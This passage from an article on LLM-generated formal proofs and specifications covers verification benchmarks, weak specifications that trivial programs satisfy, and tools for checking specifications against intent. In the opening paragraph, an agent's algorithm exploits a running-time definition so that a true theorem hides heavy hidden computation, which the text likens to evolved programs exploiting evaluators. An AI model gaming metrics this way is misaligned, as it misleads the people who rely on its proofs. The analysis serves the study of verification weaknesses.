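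Two of the 12 proofs show that a theorem can be correct without establishing what it was meant to establish. Both concern vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network. Lehre's definition of running time counts only how often an algorithm evaluates a candidate solution. In one run, the agent's algorithm used these evaluations to find out which pairs of nodes are linked, then computed the best cover without any further evaluations. The expected number of evaluations grows no faster than n³, so the algorithm looks efficient, but the theorem doesn't limit the computation between evaluations. Evolved programs find the same kind of exploit in evaluators, and the proof checker can't detect it here because the theorem is true.

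### How far LLMs can now write such proofs

LLMs have improved quickly at proving statements about code. When a large benchmark for this appeared in 2025, models solved only 27% of its Lean tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a workflow in which an expert designs the proof for one compiler transformation and an LLM adapts it to related ones.

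By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could prove every program in a benchmark of 1,007 contest problems correct. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave it the problems' specifications and code, and it proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. When the benchmark came out in May, GPT-5.5 proved 14% of the problems, though it had only one attempt at each and used a different verifier.

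Provers still have trouble with harder statements. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover that settled all 189 tasks in an established benchmark. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, it proved 52.7% of 2,000 new statements about programs translated from Rust. A score of 100% was not possible, because the collection these statements came from includes deliberately false ones.

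Even these proofs depend partly on tests. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean translations of Rust programs. To check the translations, they ran 105 of them on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the originals. Even if those 105 had been a random sample of the 1,007 programs, up to about 3% of the translations could still contain an error that such tests can expose, by the 3/n rule.

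It is now realistic to ask an LLM to prove that an evolved heuristic always stops or that every packing it produces is valid. A good worst-case ratio can be proved only if the program has one, and most evolved programs were selected for something else. Only measurement, not proof, can establish the average saving on a real workload, such as that of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule at Google, because the saving depends on which jobs arrive.

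### A proof of the wrong statement

Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list always meets both requirements, so a program that always returns an empty list would be provably correct under this specification. It also needed to require that every element in both lists appear in the result.

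The validity rule for packing has the same weakness. If it omits the requirement that every item be in exactly one bin, it only forbids overfull bins. A program that packs nothing then uses zero bins and can be correctly proved to satisfy the rule.

As LLMs take over writing the proofs, checking such statements becomes people's main task. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote some of the theorems and proofs. Lean checked the proofs, so the human reviewers' job was to judge whether the theorems expressed the intended properties. Models have also been worse at writing specifications than at writing code. According to the VeriContest figures that Serbanuta and colleagues quote, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems on the first attempt but correct specifications for only 48%.

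### Checking a specification against the intent

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so tools should make good use of the few questions a user will answer. One such tool, TiCoder, has an LLM write several versions of a program and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible result for such an input and asks whether it is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

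The same idea would suit heuristics. A tester could have an LLM write several specifications for a scheduler, then search for a placement that one accepts and another rejects. This adversarial search would target the specification rather than the heuristic. An operator who sees two copies of a database on one machine will probably object at once, even if they never thought to write the rule down.

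Dai and colleagues try to get a correct specification without involving the user. Asking an LLM for many specifications and taking the most common one can fail because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In one task, a function must return the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications, 8 wrongly allowed −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct. Dai and colleagues therefore construct two small formal languages for each task, so different in structure that the model can't carry a formula over from one to the other. The LLM writes the specification in both, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

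The table gives results on the 161 tasks with planted faults, averaged over three model settings except where it shows a range.

| | Most common answer | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted specification | 73% | 30% |
| Accepted specifications that passed every check, average per task | 21% to 43% | 38% to 65% |

The stricter method leaves most tasks without a specification, and at least a third of the specifications it accepts are still wrong. All the models were small. Larger ones would probably do better, but two versions can still match because both are based on the same misunderstanding.

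Disagreement among specifications may be the more useful result. One task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't cover the case where the first word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications gave "no" for that case, while in the other, all ten gave "yes". Both readings are defensible, so the user has to choose between them.

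Comparing a new specification with an existing reference can hide such choices. In the CLEVER audit, the agents judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had written a defensible reading of the description for 159 of the 161 tasks, and Sosso and colleagues checked those judgments. The model could prove that its specification matched the reference for only 67 tasks. Many of the other proofs failed because the reference was wrong, and some because the description allowed more than one reading.
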